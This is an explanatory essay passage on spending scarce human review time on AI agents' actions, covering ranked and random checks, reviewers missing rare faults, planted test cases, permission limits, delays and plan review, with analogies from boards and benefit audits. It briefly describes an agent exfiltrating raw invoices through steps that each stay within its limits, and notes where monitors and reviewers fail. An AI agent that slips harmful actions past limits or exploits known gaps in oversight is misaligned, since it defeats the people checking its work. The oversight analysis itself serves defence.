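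After this review, an action in either group has about a 0.6% chance of being harmful and undetected. The mathematician Bernard Koopman proved more generally in the 1950s that, if detection follows this curve, the best search leaves every place searched with the same chance of containing an undetected target. It spends no time on places where the target is too unlikely to be, such as the other 9,600 actions here. The first moments spent reviewing one of those actions are only about a thirtieth as likely to catch harm as the last moments spent on a ranked action.

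### What the overseer has to guess

In practice, the overseer knows none of these numbers. The chance that an action is harmful comes from a ranking that may be wrong. The detection rate is hard to observe, and 60% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. At a 30% detection rate, the 400 ranked checks would find 2.4 harmful actions instead of 4.8. The overseer also has to estimate how large each possible harm is, because a list ordered by probability alone doesn't account for it.

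Overestimating the risk usually does less harm than underestimating it. Lijo models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find a fault and can take extra time when it is worthwhile. The reviewer loses about 7 minutes per task by believing that faults are ten times more common than they are, and about 33 minutes by believing that they are ten times rarer. Most of those 33 minutes go to dealing with faults that got through. Lijo also tested this on an AI model that checked nine figures in each AI-drafted brief. When given an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment used one model and did not test people.

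Overseers may also fail to choose what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most participants began by grading every test themselves and comparing their grades with the system's, which removed the benefit of having the system.

### Eighty random checks a week

The allocation rule as stated counts only the harm a check directly averts, so it allots no time to random checks. But without random checks, the overseer can't know whether the ranking captures eight of the ten harmful actions or eight of several hundred.

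Suppose reviewers go back to three minutes per action and use 80 of their 400 checks on actions picked at random from outside the top 320. The 80 ranked actions they drop would have included 0.8 harmful ones, so the ranked checks now find 4.3 harmful actions a week instead of 4.8. About 2.8 harmful actions remain among the other 9,680, and the 80 random checks will find only 0.014 of them a week, or less than one a year.

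One week of random checks is also nearly useless for measuring the fault rate. If reviewers find nothing in 80 checks, the rule of three, adjusted for a 60% detection rate, gives an upper bound of about 6% (3 ÷ (80 × 0.6)), so the ranking could still be missing 600 harmful actions a week.

After a year, the reviewers will have made 4,160 random checks. If they have found nothing, the upper limit falls to 0.12%, or about 12 harmful actions a week. If they have found one harmful action, the best estimate is about four a week and the upper limit is about 18. The overseer still can't tell whether the ranking misses two or ten a week, but can be fairly sure it doesn't miss hundreds.

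The random checks would reveal a bad ranking sooner. If the ranking missed 50 harmful actions a week, the checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 12 weeks. But if the company switches to a new AI model every 12 weeks, and the old results no longer apply, even checks that find nothing can't rule out 50 missed actions a week.

These checks take four hours a week, and reviewers miss about 24 more harmful actions a year because of them. To make up for that, the overseer would have to use the results to rank about 0.8 more harmful actions a week in the top 320. An overseer could reasonably start with 80 random checks, cut the number to 20 after a good year, and raise it again when the agents change.

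*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that the sample for review include types of action where the monitor is likely to fail. The overseer then has to weight the results to match the real mix of actions. It is also better not to tell reviewers which actions were chosen at random, since they may read those less carefully.

### Why people miss rare faults

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players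 spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the worked example, 0.1% of all actions are harmful, but about 2% of those that ranking selects for review are. Ranking may therefore both show reviewers more harmful actions and make each one easier to notice.

Researchers disagree about why people more often miss targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer that nothing is there, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items does not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true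 effect may be weaker than the average.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a letter and regularly checked whether they were thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. If that is right, breaks and shorter sessions should help, but if people miss targets because they expect none, an overseer has to change what they expect. Both causes could be at work. Nearly all of this research used pictures rather than records of an AI agent's actions.

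Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most reviewers miss a fault, they will usually outvote those who notice it. An overseer can avoid this by escalating a case when any reviewer objects, but that increases false alarms.

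### Planted test cases

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was to insert short bursts of searches in which targets were common and tell people afterwards whether they had been right. That remedy also increased false alarms.

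Many airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. The planted images make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. In the European Union, screeners whose scores are too low must retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted cases in four experiments with simple letters and shapes. In one, planted cases raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a clear change in false alarms. In another, people searched for two kinds of target but the planted cases contained only one, and detection of the other kind did not improve. Reviewers who see many planted file deletions may therefore get no better at noticing data leaks.

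Feedback works best when it is about the planted cases. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right strengthens the low-prevalence effect, probably because nearly every message confirms that nothing was there. An overseer should therefore tell reviewers which planted faults they missed, but not tell them they were right each time they pass a harmless action.

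In the worked example, suppose the overseer replaces the last 20 of the 320 ranked actions with planted ones. This takes an hour a week and removes about 0.2 harmful actions from review, so reviewers find more harmful actions overall only if planting raises the detection rate from 60% to above about 62%. If it produced the full gain of 7.6 percentage points from the experiment, reviewers would find 4.7 harmful actions instead of 4.3. But a quarter of the cases in that experiment were planted. Planting that large a share here would replace so many real actions that reviewers would find slightly fewer harmful ones than with no planting.

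The better reason to plant cases is to measure the detection rate. Planting 260 actions over 13 weeks would measure it to within about 6 percentage points. The overseer needs this figure to interpret the random checks. If a year of random checks found no harmful actions, reviewers could still be missing about 12 a week if they recognised 60% of harmful actions, or about 35 a week if they recognised only 20%.

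Planted cases measure detection reliably only if they are realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of planted threats. But experienced screeners rated 34% of the images as visibly flawed or unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different tests, but they show that a high score on planted images may be weak evidence that screeners catch real threats.

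The mix of planted errors can also differ from the mix of real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, with an equal number from each category. It acknowledges that real errors may be distributed differently, and that the kinds AI systems miss may be the most common or important ones.

More planted faults can also make reviewers too suspicious. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled blood cells online. A third of the images were tests with known answers, and the share of cancerous cells among the other images was 20% throughout. When the share in the tests rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms.

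A planted case can even cause an emergency. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb, and the software failed to show that it was a test. Staff could not find the device in any bag and evacuated the airport (Schneier, 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown* reports that checkpoints closed for two hours and every arriving flight was at least 90 minutes late. A company that plants a dangerous command should make sure the command can never run and that someone besides the reviewer can identify it as a test.

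### Needing fewer decisions

Fixed limits are the simplest way to reduce the number of actions that need review or the harm that a missed one can do. A company can deny its agents permission to delete live databases or send files to outsiders. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such limits into a "behavioral envelope" that separate software enforces, so that safety does not depend on the agent's restraint. If limits stopped four of the ten harmful actions in the example, they would prevent almost as much harm as 20 hours of ranked review.

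The objection to limits is that they stop only what someone foresaw and block some legitimate work. Users who run into them too often will ask for wider permissions. An agent can also do harm through steps that each stay within the limits, like the agent that copied raw invoices into an ordinary-looking file and then asked to send it.

Making actions reversible reduces H, the size of the harm. In the earlier example, an action had a 0.1% chance of doing $50,000 of damage, and a $2 review averted $30 of expected harm. If a backup limits the damage to $500, the same review averts only 30 cents and is no longer worthwhile. But a backup helps only if someone notices the damage and the backup survives. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data. Some harm, such as the disclosure of a secret, can't be undone.

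The company can delay irreversible actions so that reviewers have time to check them before they take effect. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, the company in the example would have 80 a week, and spending three minutes on each, as with the random checks, would take reviewers four hours.

Delaying an action achieves nothing if nobody reviews it in the meantime, and it can be harmful when the action is urgent. Jarmak points out that if the agent keeps working while it waits, other actions may already depend on the delayed one by the time it is refused. If everything stops, one doubtful case holds up unrelated work. An approval can also go out of date, so the company needs to check that nothing important has changed before the action runs.

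Reviewing plans instead of steps cuts the number of decisions most. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. With a review every ten steps, 10,000 actions a week would require 1,000 decisions, at 72 seconds each. If each plan covered 100 actions, reviewers would have 100 plans and could spend five minutes on each in just over eight hours. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

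A sound plan can still lead to a harmful action, because the agent may depart from it or the plan may leave out the dangerous detail. A plan can also grow during the work and lead the agent to change things the user never discussed. An AI monitor could compare each action with the approved plan and send people only the actions that depart from it. This works best when the plan states what the agent may not touch, since monitors do much better when given the rules.

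### A board's year and an inspectorate's

The same rule applies to a board with 40 hours of meetings a year. Suppose a proposed acquisition has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $50 million. The directors have already discussed it for five hours, and five more would raise their chance of finding the flaw by 5 percentage points, averting an expected loss of $0.5 million (0.2 × 0.05 × $50 million). Suppose the company also has a 5% chance of a safety failure that would cost $100 million, and five hours on safety reporting would give the board a 20% chance of preventing it. That would avert an expected loss of $1 million (0.05 × 0.2 × $100 million). The board should spend the five hours on safety, even though the acquisition looks riskier and has a deadline.

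The board could also have internal auditors visit three of the company's 60 sites each year, chosen at random, and report directly to the directors. The directors would then learn about some sites that management had not selected for them, though even five years of visits that found no faults would rule out only a fault rate above about 18%. They could test the hotline by having an auditor submit a made-up complaint and checking whether it reaches the audit committee.

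An inspectorate should budget inspectors' days rather than visits. If a full day at one factory prevents 0.8 injuries and the first half-day prevents 0.5, splitting the day between two similar factories prevents 1.0. The research on OSHA's lottery suggests that the inspectorate should also favour the sites where a visit would prevent the most injuries.

US food-benefit agencies already combine random and targeted checks. Each month, states thoroughly review a random sample of households, and the federal government uses the results to estimate how much each state overpays or underpays. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. To reduce errors, some states also have experienced staff check selected cases before benefits are paid.

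*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates several ways to target these earlier checks. In one, reviewers search the riskiest cases for errors. In another, an AI system flags specific discrepancies. Reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, before they search any unflagged cases. Under the main assumptions, the first method costs about seven times as much as the second.

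Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are genuine, and reviewers correct 80% of the genuine errors they check, so a reviewer makes about 7.7 corrections an hour. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so a reviewer can correct at most three parts an hour this way, even if every part contains an error. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage held under a wide range of other assumptions, but noted that AI's ability to find these errors is still largely unproven. The simulated AI system also can't flag income from a job that an applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no evidence of it. The random reviews are more likely to find such income, because auditors interview the household again and collect new information.
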